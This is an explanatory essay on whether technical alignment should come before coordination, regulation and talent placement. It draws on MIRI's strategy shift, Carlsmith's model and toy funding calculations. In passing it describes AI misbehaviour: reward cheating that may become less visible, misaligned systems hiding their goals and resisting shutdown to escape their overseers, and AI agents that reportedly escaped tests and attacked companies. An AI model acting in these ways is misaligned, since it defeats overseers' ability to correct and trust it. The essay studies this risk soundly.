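# Should technical alignment come before coordination, regulation and placing people in AI companies and governments?

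## What is being ranked, and what would it mean for alignment to come first?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though companies define it differently. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) cites two definitions. Google DeepMind calls a system "competent AGI" when it matches the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, while OpenAI's charter reserves the term for systems that act with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models.

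People who fear what an AGI might do disagree about how to prepare for it. Some want more research on how to make one do what its developers intend. Others would rather fund efforts to slow development, regulate it, or place people in the companies and agencies that make the decisions.

### The work that competes for money and people

Technical alignment is research and engineering meant to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, describes the aim as a superintelligence that "actually does what we ask the way we mean it". Christiano is an alignment researcher who co-invented a training technique behind ChatGPT. In a typical piece of alignment work, a researcher notices that a model cheats to get high scores, changes the training so that cheating lowers the score, and then checks whether the model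 has stopped cheating or now does it less visibly. Both happen, according to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

Coordination means agreements among companies or states about how fast and under what conditions to develop AI. In September 2026, for example, presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel through which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other. Regulation means binding rules that a government imposes on AI developers, such as a duty to report safety incidents. The channel depends partly on such a duty. No US federal law contains one, as Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an analysis in the Slovenian press, points out, so Washington may have little to send. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees tentative signs of large majorities for mandatory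 incident reporting in the Congress elected in November 2026.

Talent placement means helping people who worry about AI risk into jobs at AI companies or in governments. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours does this when it urges its audience to find a full-time job on the problem. Christiano has held such jobs. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, led safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Placement partly overlaps with the other items on the list, because a person placed at a company may do alignment research and a person placed at an agency may write rules.

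The case for expecting catastrophe from an unaligned AGI, much as Jha and colleagues present it, starts with a gap between the goal developers specify and the goal a system has after training. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without people who can switch the system off. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown, and if it were smarter than its overseers, it would do best to hide its goal until they could no longer interfere. Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He adds that anybody's number is a subjective opinion, because no quantitative model or comparable past event supports a particular figure. Other researchers reject the whole argument. Jha and colleagues quote Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, who finds the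 worry "ridiculously overblown".

### Three meanings of "first"

"Alignment first" can be a claim about time, that nobody should do anything else until somebody has solved alignment. It can be a claim about the margin, that the next dollar or person should go to alignment, whatever everyone else is already doing. Or it can be a claim about importance, that nothing else matters without alignment.

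Suppose a donor with a million dollars is convinced that humanity will not survive AGI unless someone learns to align it, and so fully accepts the claim about importance. She also finds that the alignment groups she trusts have more money than they can spend, while a campaign for an incident-reporting law cannot pay a lawyer. She gives the million to the campaign, and so rejects the claim about the margin. She also rejects the claim about time, because she sees no reason for the lawyer to wait for the researchers. Another donor, who believes that a lasting ban on AGI would also save humanity, does not think alignment is indispensable, but may still fund an alignment group because that is where her money would do the most good this year.

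Of the three claims, only the one about the margin can tell a funder where to send money. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, ask roughly how people should divide the money and effort they can still add, given that substantial amounts already go to both aligning AI and slowing it down. This claim is also the hardest of the three to settle by argument alone, since the answer changes with what others fund.

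### What a critical path is

People who favour alignment sometimes call it the critical path to a safe AGI. The term comes from project planning, where it means the chain of steps in which any delay holds up the whole project.

| Task | Weeks | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | – |
| Building the deck | 6 | Design |
| Permit | 3 | Design |
| Installation | 2 | Deck and permit |

Design, deck and installation take 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 weeks. Design, permit and installation take 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 weeks. The village therefore waits 12 weeks for the bridge. The chain through the deck is the critical path, and the permit has 3 weeks of slack. If a second welder shortens the work on the deck by a week, the bridge opens a week earlier, but a second clerk who shortens the permit by a week doesn't change the opening date.

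This arithmetic supports the claim about the margin, but only within limits. If the village cuts the work on the deck from 6 weeks to 2, the bridge opens after 9 weeks, not 8, because the permit has become the bottleneck. And a second welder is worth hiring only if two welders are faster than one. The arithmetic doesn't show that the deck is more important than the permit, because the village needs both. It also doesn't show that the village should finish the deck before applying for the permit, since doing so would take 15 weeks.

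Calling alignment the critical path implies that it will take longer than the laws, agreements and careers that have to be ready alongside it, and that more money or people would shorten the work. Either claim could be false even if alignment is indispensable.

The metaphor also fails in an important way, because a company can release an AGI that nobody has aligned, whereas a village cannot open a bridge that has no deck. Effort can therefore help by delaying AGI as well as by speeding up alignment work, and the bridge project has no counterpart to that delay.

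### Where alignment sits among the other parts

Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019) first divides the work of making AI go well into three tasks: making AI systems aligned, making them competent, and coping with their impacts. He uses "aligned" narrowly, to mean that a system is trying to do what its operator wants. He would class a system's mistakes in trying to do so as a problem of competence, and the harm to other people from an order it carries out faithfully as a problem of impacts.

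The alignment branch includes work on the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Researchers can lower the tax by finding cheaper methods, but getting developers to accept what remains is largely work for boards, regulators and negotiators. A summary for the Alignment Newsletter, posted under Christiano's breakdown, notes that strategy and policy work therefore appears in two places, once in helping developers bear the tax and once in handling AI's impacts, and that better coordination often helps with both. Anyone who uses this breakdown to put "alignment" first is therefore also putting some policy work first.

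In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, divides the problem into three abilities a civilisation needs. Safety progress is "our ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely". Capability restraint is the ability to steer and hold back the development of more capable AI when safety requires it. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is.

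Carlsmith ties these together with a simple model. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range, restraint holds the frontier back, and the developer uses risk evaluation to estimate how much room is left. He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight to find it (risk evaluation), but they also need the discipline to stand still until the slime has melted (restraint).

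Unlike the footbridge, this model lets a funder compare a later AGI with a faster alignment method, because both are ways of keeping the frontier inside the range. The two also depend on each other. Carlsmith observes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that many versions of restraint give people more time to make progress on safety. A pause in which nobody learns anything therefore achieves less than it could.

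Carlsmith's terms do not map exactly onto the four kinds of work. Safety progress includes technical alignment, but also limiting what a rogue system could do and hardening the rest of the world against it. Safety cases, which are evidence-backed, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, fall under risk evaluation, though Carlsmith notes that they overlap with safety progress. Restraint need not involve a government or an agreement. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes what one company can do alone, such as using its lead over competitors to do safety work or dropping out of the race, from restraint that several companies or states exercise together. Coordination and regulation are ways to bring about this collective restraint.

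### One word for several technical aims

People who agree to put alignment first may still want different research, because "alignment" can mean different things. Jha and colleagues distinguish three ideals. Under "task reliability", an AI is aligned if it does what people want it to do. Under "social judiciousness", it is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Under "takeover avoidance", it is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. A recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers asked, can be reliable at its task and still contribute to addiction or polarisation.

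The ideals can conflict. Making a language model invent fewer facts reduces misinformation and pleases users, but someone worried about takeover may object to it because it makes the system more competent without adding a safeguard. Nobody seems to know how large this conflict is in practice, and Jha and colleagues list it as a question for future experiments.

People dispute the ranking because they fear an AI takeover, so the alignment research being ranked against treaties and laws is the research that bears on takeover. Money labelled "alignment" may fund other work. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, described language models as "not aligned with their users" because they could be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. Companies have commercial reasons to fix such faults, so a large budget for fixing them is little evidence of whether takeover research is short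 of money.

### Who holds which position

OpenAI's former "superalignment" team relied almost entirely on technical work. It wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to align superintelligence with its help. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are at the opposite extreme. By January 2024, they held that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of cognitive ability. Carlsmith wants serious effort on both safety progress and capability restraint.

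Christiano has changed his position since Bergal (2019) interviewed him, in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, as someone relatively hopeful about advanced AI. In November 2026 he argued that the world should probably slow down now, though he still leads a group that works on a theoretical backup plan for alignment. The forum post *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, by a user called sammyboiz, asks effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, to put advocacy for a pause or treaty ahead of alignment research. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has set out a five-part plan for AI legislation, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours puts talent placement first in his advice to individuals, which is to take a full-time job on the problem if they can and to speak up in public if they cannot.

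A dispute in November 2026 revealed finer divisions among people who would all welcome a slowdown. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause. If that fails, he wants to keep a fallback in which the more careful companies build powerful AI before their rivals and use their lead to make it safe. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is in practice the usual argument for racing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, holds that people who help build something that might kill everyone should stop, and ideally tell everyone else to stop too. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional pause in which one company halts its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if nobody follows. Herd and cousin_it began their exchange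 disagreeing about whether to align AI or slow it, and report that by the end their positions had "converged a lot".

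## Does everything else depend on solving alignment?

People who want the next dollar to go to alignment often start from the claim that nothing else matters without it. Their argument, at its strongest, runs like this:

1. Someone will build AGI sooner or later.
2. If nobody has worked out how to align it by then, the result is a catastrophe, whoever builds it.
3. So influence, money and laws matter only through their effect on whether somebody solves alignment in time.
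4. So the next dollar or person should go to alignment research.

In December 2023 one proponent summarized most of this as a race between two engineering problems, how to build a superintelligent AI and how to build an aligned one. On this view, everyone dies if the first is solved first, but if alignment is solved first, everyone gets something close to utopia and it would hardly matter which company delivered it. The head of OpenAI would share everyone else's fate either way, so all he gains from his position is a chance to influence which problem is solved first. The proponent saw people who speed up work on the wrong problem as confused rather than evil, so the remedy is to explain their mistake to them.

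Even this version doesn't establish the claim about the next dollar, because slowing work on the unaligned system could also change the order.

### Could people simply not build it?

AGI is not inevitable if governments can prevent it for long enough. Some people who fear AGI think that either a complete technical solution or competent world governance would mostly suffice. They argue that governments able to stop everybody from building AGI indefinitely could also solve many other coordination problems, and the world would prosper without AGI. They also argue that if researchers could make an AGI do exactly what its builders want, the world would need little governance, because most of the builders would be decent people who want to stay alive. Others reply that neither the technical solution nor the governance will be close to perfect. They expect a poorly organised international regime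 and half-aligned systems to hold off disaster together for a while.

The answer greatly affects where money should go. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers have a 10% chance of solving alignment in time, that governments have a 30% chance of controlling AGI competently, and that the two chances are independent. If either success is enough, things go well unless both fail, so the chance of a good outcome is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37%. If both are needed, the chance is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%.

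| | Chance of a good outcome | Gain from one more point on alignment | Gain from one more point on governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 37% | 0.7 points | 0.9 points |
| The world needs both | 3% | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

Given the same odds, someone who thinks the world needs both alignment and governance should favour alignment, because it is less likely to succeed, while someone who thinks either is enough should favour governance. This assumes that raising either chance by a percentage point takes the same effort, and nobody knows whether it does. The two chances are also unlikely to be independent, since a halt would give researchers more time to work on alignment.

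The usual objection to relying on governance is that it cannot prevent dangerous AI for long. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so about two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others can too. In his view, even if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay this unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere.

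A worldwide ban is unlikely to last a century unless its risk of collapsing in any given year is very low. If that risk were 2%, the ban would have about a 67% chance of lasting twenty years (0.98²⁰), a 36% chance of lasting fifty, and a 13% chance of lasting a century. For a 90% chance of lasting a century, the annual risk could be only about 0.1%. The risk may change over time, since cheaper chips would raise it and more skilled inspectors might lower it. But a ban of a few decades is a much more modest goal than a permanent one, and people who say that "prevention won't work" don't always make clear which of the two they mean.

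MIRI, the best-known advocate of prevention, asks for a long ban and not a permanent one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that would last "until AI development can proceed without these risks". Artificial superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human. MIRI's leaders have written that they would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed it. Aaron Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, gives the need for time to develop safe methods as one motive for a treaty, and admits that verifying compliance would be hard. (Whether states would agree to a halt at all is a separate matter.)

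Soares has suggested that researchers use the delay to work on enhancing human cognition or running emulations of human brains on computers, instead of trying to build AGI from scratch. The smarter humans would then work out alignment, so his plan still depends on somebody solving it. He thinks regulators could judge this work more easily than they could judge when it is safe to resume AI development, because its risks are lower and its criteria for success are clearer. Critics think brain emulation is many decades away. By the arithmetic above, a ban with a 2% annual risk of failing would probably not last that long. Some also doubt that an emulated person would be safe after becoming far more capable than everyone else.

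If prevention did work for a century, an alignment grant made this year would have little effect on the result. The argument bears on where the next dollar should go only if "sooner or later" means fairly soon. MIRI does expect AI more capable than any human fairly soon. *The Problem* (2024) says it would be moderately surprising if such AI were still two decades away.

### How certain does the catastrophe have to be?

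In his 2022 case for the second premise, Yudkowsky set a low standard for alignment. He would accept a powerful AGI that could carry out one enormous task with less than a 50% chance of killing a billion people, but he argued that nobody was on course to build even that. Developers normally learn from failure, but he argued that they would not survive the first failure of a system able to kill everyone. They therefore have to train the system while it is too weak to be dangerous, and hope that what it learned still holds once it is strong enough to deceive or replace its overseers. He did not call alignment impossible, and thought researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

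"Whoever builds it" matters in this argument because caution at one company doesn't protect anyone from the others. If researchers at a careful company found that their model was planning to kill people and declined to run it, a less careful company would run its own two years later. For the same reason, Yudkowsky thought somebody would have to align a system powerful enough to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one, so aligning a weak system would not be enough.

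Other people at MIRI state the danger almost as strongly. According to MIRI, its research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Soares was a little more guarded in a 2026 interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes*. He compared the claim that everyone will die to a warning that the passengers of a bus will die if it goes over a cliff. A tree might catch the bus, he said, but it is common sense to stop the bus before arguing about the exact odds. By contrast, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, sees "zero chance" that AI will end humanity.

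The word "only" in the third step would be wrong if the catastrophe were merely likely rather than nearly certain. If an unaligned AGI had a 40% chance of killing everyone, that would justify an enormous effort to prevent it, but in the other 60% of cases people would go on living in a world with AGI. They would care a great deal about who owned it and what laws bound the owner, so work on those laws would have value even if alignment were never solved.

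"Only" also requires that an aligned AGI turn out well whoever controls it. David Krueger, then a professor at Cambridge, doubted this in *Current Issues in AI Safety* (Gleave, Krueger, Krakovna and colleagues, 2024), a panel discussion published by the research organisation FAR.AI. He put the risk of extinction from AI, or something equally bad, at perhaps 70 or 80%, and estimated that a perfect solution to alignment would cut it roughly in half. His figures are guesses, as all such estimates are, but if they are about right, a large risk would remain after alignment was solved, and reducing it would take other kinds of work.

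Even if alignment is solved, whoever builds AGI still has to use the solution. Some technical researchers think this would be easy, because the top companies want to make money and not die, and so would adopt a method that researchers could prove works. This assumes that the companies can see the danger, trust a method from outside, and have time to discuss it calmly. In an international crisis, a government might take over the project and race to finish it, and might suspect that a safety method from abroad was sabotage. People who work on policy point out that some safety measures for nuclear weapons were adopted decades after they were invented. Laws and well-placed people could therefore help get a solution adopted, even if they contributed nothing to the research.

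### An indispensable step can be a poor use of money

Even if all these objections fail and everything does depend on whether somebody solves alignment in time, it doesn't follow that the next dollar should go to alignment research.

Suppose a small company cannot sell its new drug without a trial that follows patients for two years. More doctors might recruit the patients faster, but money can't shorten the two years of follow-up. If the company is likely to go bankrupt in eighteen months, it should spend its money on surviving longer rather than on the trial, even though everything depends on the trial.

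Alignment may be partly like this. Yudkowsky expects some of the most dangerous behaviour to appear only in systems capable enough to get away with it. If he is right, adding more researchers would not let them observe it beforehand. They can try to provoke similar behaviour in weaker systems, but he thinks they would have to guess correctly what to provoke.

He also doubted in 2022 that the field could make use of more money. He thought a billion dollars would produce mostly noise, because neither the funders nor most of the researchers could tell real progress from work that merely looked like it. He didn't expect that paying celebrated scientists from other fields $5 million each would help either, but he had slightly more hope for credibly promising large rewards for good work once it was done. This is one severe critic's opinion of the field in 2022, and it may well have been wrong then.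 But it is consistent with every premise of the argument from necessity, and he held it while insisting more strongly than anyone else that survival depended on alignment.

The sooner AGI arrives, the more urgent alignment becomes, but the less a newly hired researcher can finish beforehand. If time is scarcer than researchers, a law or treaty that delays AGI may do more for alignment than a grant to an alignment group. Whether time is scarcer depends on how much an extra year would advance alignment compared with an extra researcher, and the premises alone don't establish that.

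### If one route is closed, is the other open?

Another argument for putting alignment first starts from pessimism about politics. In the panel discussion *Current Issues in AI Safety*, Robert Trager recalls visiting AI researchers in Oxford in 2019, as a political scientist who was then at UCLA, and hearing people say, "We don't have a solution to world peace, so we need a technical solution". He told the panel that this made no sense to him because the conclusion didn't follow. Some problems have social solutions, others have technical ones, and often people need both. The disagreement was one of his reasons for entering the field, and he now directs an AI governance institute at Oxford.

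Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* instead argues that an international prohibition is the only solution, because no technical solution is in sight for keeping humans in control of AIs vastly smarter than themselves.

If humanity needs either a political or a technical solution, then the failure of politics means it needs a technical one, but it doesn't show that anyone can find one. The two arguments also can't settle the dispute, because each side assumes the other's route is difficult and says little about the difficulty of its own. A funder needs to estimate how difficult each route is.

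Trager expects that neither solution will be complete. He thinks politicians would probably act if everyone could see the point at which AI became dangerous, because nobody would want to cross it. And if researchers could make AI safe no matter what people tried to do with it, the technical solution would be enough. But he thinks developers will more likely face a trade-off between safety and performance, which better methods will ease but not remove. A developer with a better method could then build a safer system, or a more capable one that is about as dangerous as before, so technical work cannot be the full answer as long as the trade-off exists.

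This leads Trager to technical work other than alignment. Countries that agree not to race need a way to verify that the others are complying, and he would look there first if the fear is too little time. He also wants to know what companies that rent out computing power could learn about their customers' projects, so that they could refuse suspicious ones as banks refuse suspicious payments. He presents this as plausible, not established. Still, it complicates the ranking, because programmers who want to reduce the risk can do technical work other than alignment.

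### Why MIRI stopped putting alignment first

MIRI has tested the argument from necessity on itself more thoroughly than any other organisation. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. It later worked on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and in 2017 it began a research programme that involved more engineering. By December 2020 Soares was reporting that this programme had largely failed.

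In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably rank above research from then on. Its reason was that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It listed three objectives:

- In policy, it wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understands such systems far better and can keep them from malicious or careless people.
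- In communications, it wanted to explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly to support the policy objective.
- In research, it would keep some alignment work going, though with less hope that the work would bear fruit unless policy bought more time.

In MIRI's newsletter, Harlan Stewart of the communications team summarised the change as growing pessimism about solving alignment in time and growing hope, "relatively speaking", about agreements between governments. A companion document on communications said more bluntly that MIRI aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

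This hope came from the reception MIRI's leaders got in 2023, which was much better than they had expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. At a US Senate forum that December, the majority leader opened by asking those present for their probability that AI would lead to doomsday. MIRI's leaders still thought their policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan they knew of seemed even less likely to. This is a better argument than the inference Trager objected to, because it is based on comparing the chances of both routes rather than only on the poor chances of one.

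MIRI accepts that an unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, but has chosen to put other work ahead of technical alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares went further than MIRI, holding that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability. Their view implies that even a well-funded alignment field would be working on the wrong thing.

The announcement recorded one internal dissent. The dissenter agreed that a policy push could help in the short term, but thought MIRI was best at research and wanted more of it directed at safety standards and other questions regulators would need answered. The dissenter also expected to achieve more by influencing decision-makers at AI companies than by waiting for substantial regulation in the following one to three years.

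### What the change has brought

One critic predicted at the time that the move would probably do more harm than good, because MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people who might have helped to solve the problem. Others welcomed the change but wondered whether a staff hired for its technical ability could do political work.

MIRI has made this change. By December 2025, MIRI (2025) described itself as having a communications team and a governance team, and as also supporting "a small amount" of alignment research. It projected a 2026 budget of about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. Most of the governance work counts as research in that budget, so the share for alignment must be small. In June 2026, MIRI's newsletter *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) reported that, of the four scenarios for governing AI its researchers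 had compared, only a global halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. Soares told Exame that the United States and China should treat advanced chips like fissile material, with known locations and international monitoring. He compared the safety teams at AI companies to alchemists who install fume hoods, which help but don't make the potion of immortality work.

Donors supported the new strategy after some hesitation, so the critic was wrong if he expected it to find no support. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser raised about $3.4 million, or 56% of its goal, and that further donations helped roughly triple MIRI's reserves.

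The evidence on political influence is harder to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. It became a bestseller, and MIRI says that various members of Congress told its staff it had influenced their thinking. Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January 2026, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). In April Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a forum on the existential threat of AI and the need for international cooperation. But according to MIRI, he also told the audience that the Senate had held "no serious discussion about this existential threat".

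By November 2026, MIRI could point to calls for a possible slowdown from AI company chiefs and more than a thousand employees. But AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked real companies that summer, and those incidents may explain the calls better than anything MIRI wrote. Nearly all the evidence for MIRI's influence also comes from MIRI. It shows that politicians have paid attention, which is more than the critic expected, but the international halt MIRI was aiming for hasn't happened.

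The clearest loss from discouraging researchers is in the mathematical theory that MIRI used to house. In a discussion under a June newsletter by MIRI (2024), a commenter complained that this work still had no new institutional home. A network set up for the purpose had applied for funding for several former MIRI researchers but received relatively little, so individuals had to apply separately. Yudkowsky and Soares had lost hope in their favoured lines of research before the change of strategy, so in their view MIRI gave up little. Someone who valued the theory more would consider its dispersal a real loss. The critic's larger fear was that MIRI's despair would keep newcomers out of alignment altogether, and the dispersal of a few theorists is weak evidence either way.

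## How much does another researcher buy compared with another year?

A donor who accepts that alignment is indispensable can fund more researchers or fund efforts to gain more time, such as a campaign to delay AGI. To compare the two, she needs to know how many extra researchers would advance alignment as much as one extra year.

Nobody has measured this. Around the end of 2024, someone who wanted governments to spend more on alignment proposed a deliberately crude formula:

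progress = T × √N

T is the number of years left, and N is the number of trained researchers who work on alignment throughout. Doubling T doubles progress, but doubling N multiplies it by only about 1.4.

### Working the formula through

Suppose AGI is four years away and 1,000 people work on alignment. They make 4 × √1,000 ≈ 126 units of progress, and a fifth year would bring that to 158. To reach 158 in four years, the field would need (5/4)² × 1,000, or about 1,560 researchers. One more year is therefore worth about 560 more researchers, all of them trained and at work from the first day.

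| Years left | Size of field that would match one more year for 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 2,250 |
| 4 | 1,560 |
| 10 | 1,210 |

The extra year also costs less in salaries. Employing 1,000 people for a fifth year costs 1,000 annual salaries, while employing 560 extra people for four years costs about 2,250. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year (an invented figure), the difference is about $375 million. On these assumptions, the donor could pay up to that much for a campaign certain to win a year's delay, or about $19 million for one with a 5% chance.

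The formula's proposer nevertheless concluded that money was easier to get than time. Doubling the time might also double N, because newcomers could finish their training, and progress would then rise by a factor of 2√2, or about 2.8. Matching that with money alone would require the field to grow eightfold, from about $0.2 billion a year to $1.6 billion. The proposer guessed that doubling the time would mean a ten-year delay and cost AI companies $5 trillion.

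Donors wouldn't pay that $5,000 billion, but companies would fight hard to avoid losing it. The proposer guessed elsewhere that making a government spend $1 is about as hard as making it sacrifice $10 to $100 of future economic value. At that rate, getting the delay would be as hard as getting a government to spend $50–500 billion, whereas the larger alignment budget would take an extra $14 billion over ten years. Funding is therefore much easier to get by this estimate, but the result depends on a ratio for which nobody has any evidence.

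### What the square root assumes

The square root lies between two extremes. If alignment depends on one lucky idea, and each researcher has the same independent chance of finding it in any given month, then doubling the number of researchers halves the expected wait. Progress is then proportional to the number of researchers, and 1,250 are enough to match the fifth year. If newcomers mostly repeat what others are doing, the returns are much worse. Matching the fifth year would take about 2,440 researchers with a fourth root and about 9,300 with a tenth root.

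The formula also requires that researchers' contributions add up to progress. One sceptic doubts that most technical safety researchers could make important progress now, and would expect "highly underwhelming" results if a major country spent $100 billion on the problem today. Yudkowsky similarly worries that new money would mostly produce noise. Noise could even make the exponent negative if good researchers had to spend their time reading bad papers.

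New researchers also need time to train. If that takes two of the four years, the field would have to grow to 2,250 people, rather than 1,560, to match the extra year.

The value of an extra year also depends on when it comes, though people often argue about "a pause" as if the timing made no difference. In the full version of the formula, the productivity of alignment work varies with how capable AI systems are at the time. Say a year of work is worth 1 unit in each of the first three years and 3 units in the last, when researchers can study systems close to AGI. Another year like the last would raise total progress by half, and matching that without the extra year would take 2,250 researchers. Another year like the first would raise it by a sixth, which only about 1,360 researchers could match. The sceptic about spending favours slowing down for roughly this reason, expecting researchers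 to have a decent idea of what they need about three years before AI transforms the world.

Finally, how much safety the extra progress brings depends on how much progress a working method requires. Going from 126 to 158 units would be enough if the method takes 150, but if it takes 1,000, neither the extra year nor the extra researchers would be enough.

### Work that has to happen in order

Research is parallel when many people can do different parts of it at once, and serial when each step needs the result of the one before. Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers could do 900 of them in separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them.

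If AGI is 26 years away in this example, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 years of parallel work. If AGI is 4 years away, 560 more researchers or one more year would make no difference, and only a delay of at least 21 years would help.

Soares aimed the argument at people who justify research that makes AI more capable by saying that it helps alignment even more. He thinks they are using up the time left for serial work, which is the bottleneck, to get parallel work done. He considers observing how current models behave mostly parallel. He considers theory mostly serial, because a field often builds on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in them, sees how to replace them. He cites general relativity as something that probably needed one person to withdraw for years and rethink the basics.

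Readers of the note disagreed about how much of alignment work is serial. One pointed out that all its examples came from mathematics and theoretical science, whereas engineering goes much faster when a country puts more people on it, as happens in wartime. The reply was that engineers need a well-specified problem, and nobody yet knew how to align an AGI even in principle. Another reader thought rough methods might be good enough. Researchers would align today's systems imperfectly and use them to help align slightly better ones, which would work as long as developers didn't build anything too powerful for those methods to handle. The reader who had raised wartime engineering also objected that favouring serial work assumes people can tell in advance which work is serial, when parallel experiments may be how they find out.

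I think the last objection rightly limits how funders can use the distinction, but it doesn't shorten the serial work.

The field has grown mostly in directions Soares would call parallel. Among all papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, a language-model classifier labelled 2,328 as AI safety. Of these, 657 were on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and only 27 were on agent foundations, the theoretical work Soares wanted more people to do. Theorists often publish elsewhere, so the true gap is smaller. Some interpretability work may also be serial, such as finding the right way to interpret a new kind of model.

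### Early work and late work

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) asks when people should do each kind of work. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may find that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that others would have done the work anyway.

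Ord weighed this against several reasons to act early. A change of course achieves more the sooner it comes. Skills, efficient organisations and political influence keep producing benefits once acquired. Recruiting and fundraising can grow exponentially, and he thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He was least sure about serial depth, the need to do some work in sequence, which Soares later stressed, because examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

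He concluded that people should build the movement and gather flexible resources first, and do most of the specialist research later. Research done immediately might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real or gives the field academic credibility.

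All this assumed that most of the AI risk was 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. If AGI is a few years away, most of the argument reverses. A movement that grows by 21% a year becomes about 300 times larger in thirty years if nothing stops it, but only about twice as large in four. Nearsightedness matters less, since researchers can now experiment on systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. Serial projects that take decades are no longer worth starting unless someone also delays AGI long enough to finish them. A junior government post taken for the influence it might bring in fifteen years also loses much of its value, though a post with influence now does not.

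In his later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that plans should account for this uncertainty, especially a whole community's plans. One person has to choose a career, but a community can both pay for research that helps if AGI comes in 2028 and train people whose work will matter only if it comes in 2045.

### Adding adoption and prevention

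The formula with the square root covers only progress on alignment. A second model, purely illustrative and with invented numbers, also covers whether anyone uses the result:

- A is the chance that a working alignment method exists in time, here 0.2.
- G is the chance that whoever builds AGI uses the method, here 0.5.
- B is the chance that people prevent AGI lastingly, here 0.1.

Things go well if prevention lasts, or if it fails but a method exists and the builder uses it. The chance of success is B + (1 − B) × A × G = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.19.

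| Change | Chance of success | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | – |
| A rises by 0.05 | 0.213 | 0.023 |
| G rises by 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.009 |
| B rises by 0.05 | 0.235 | 0.045 |

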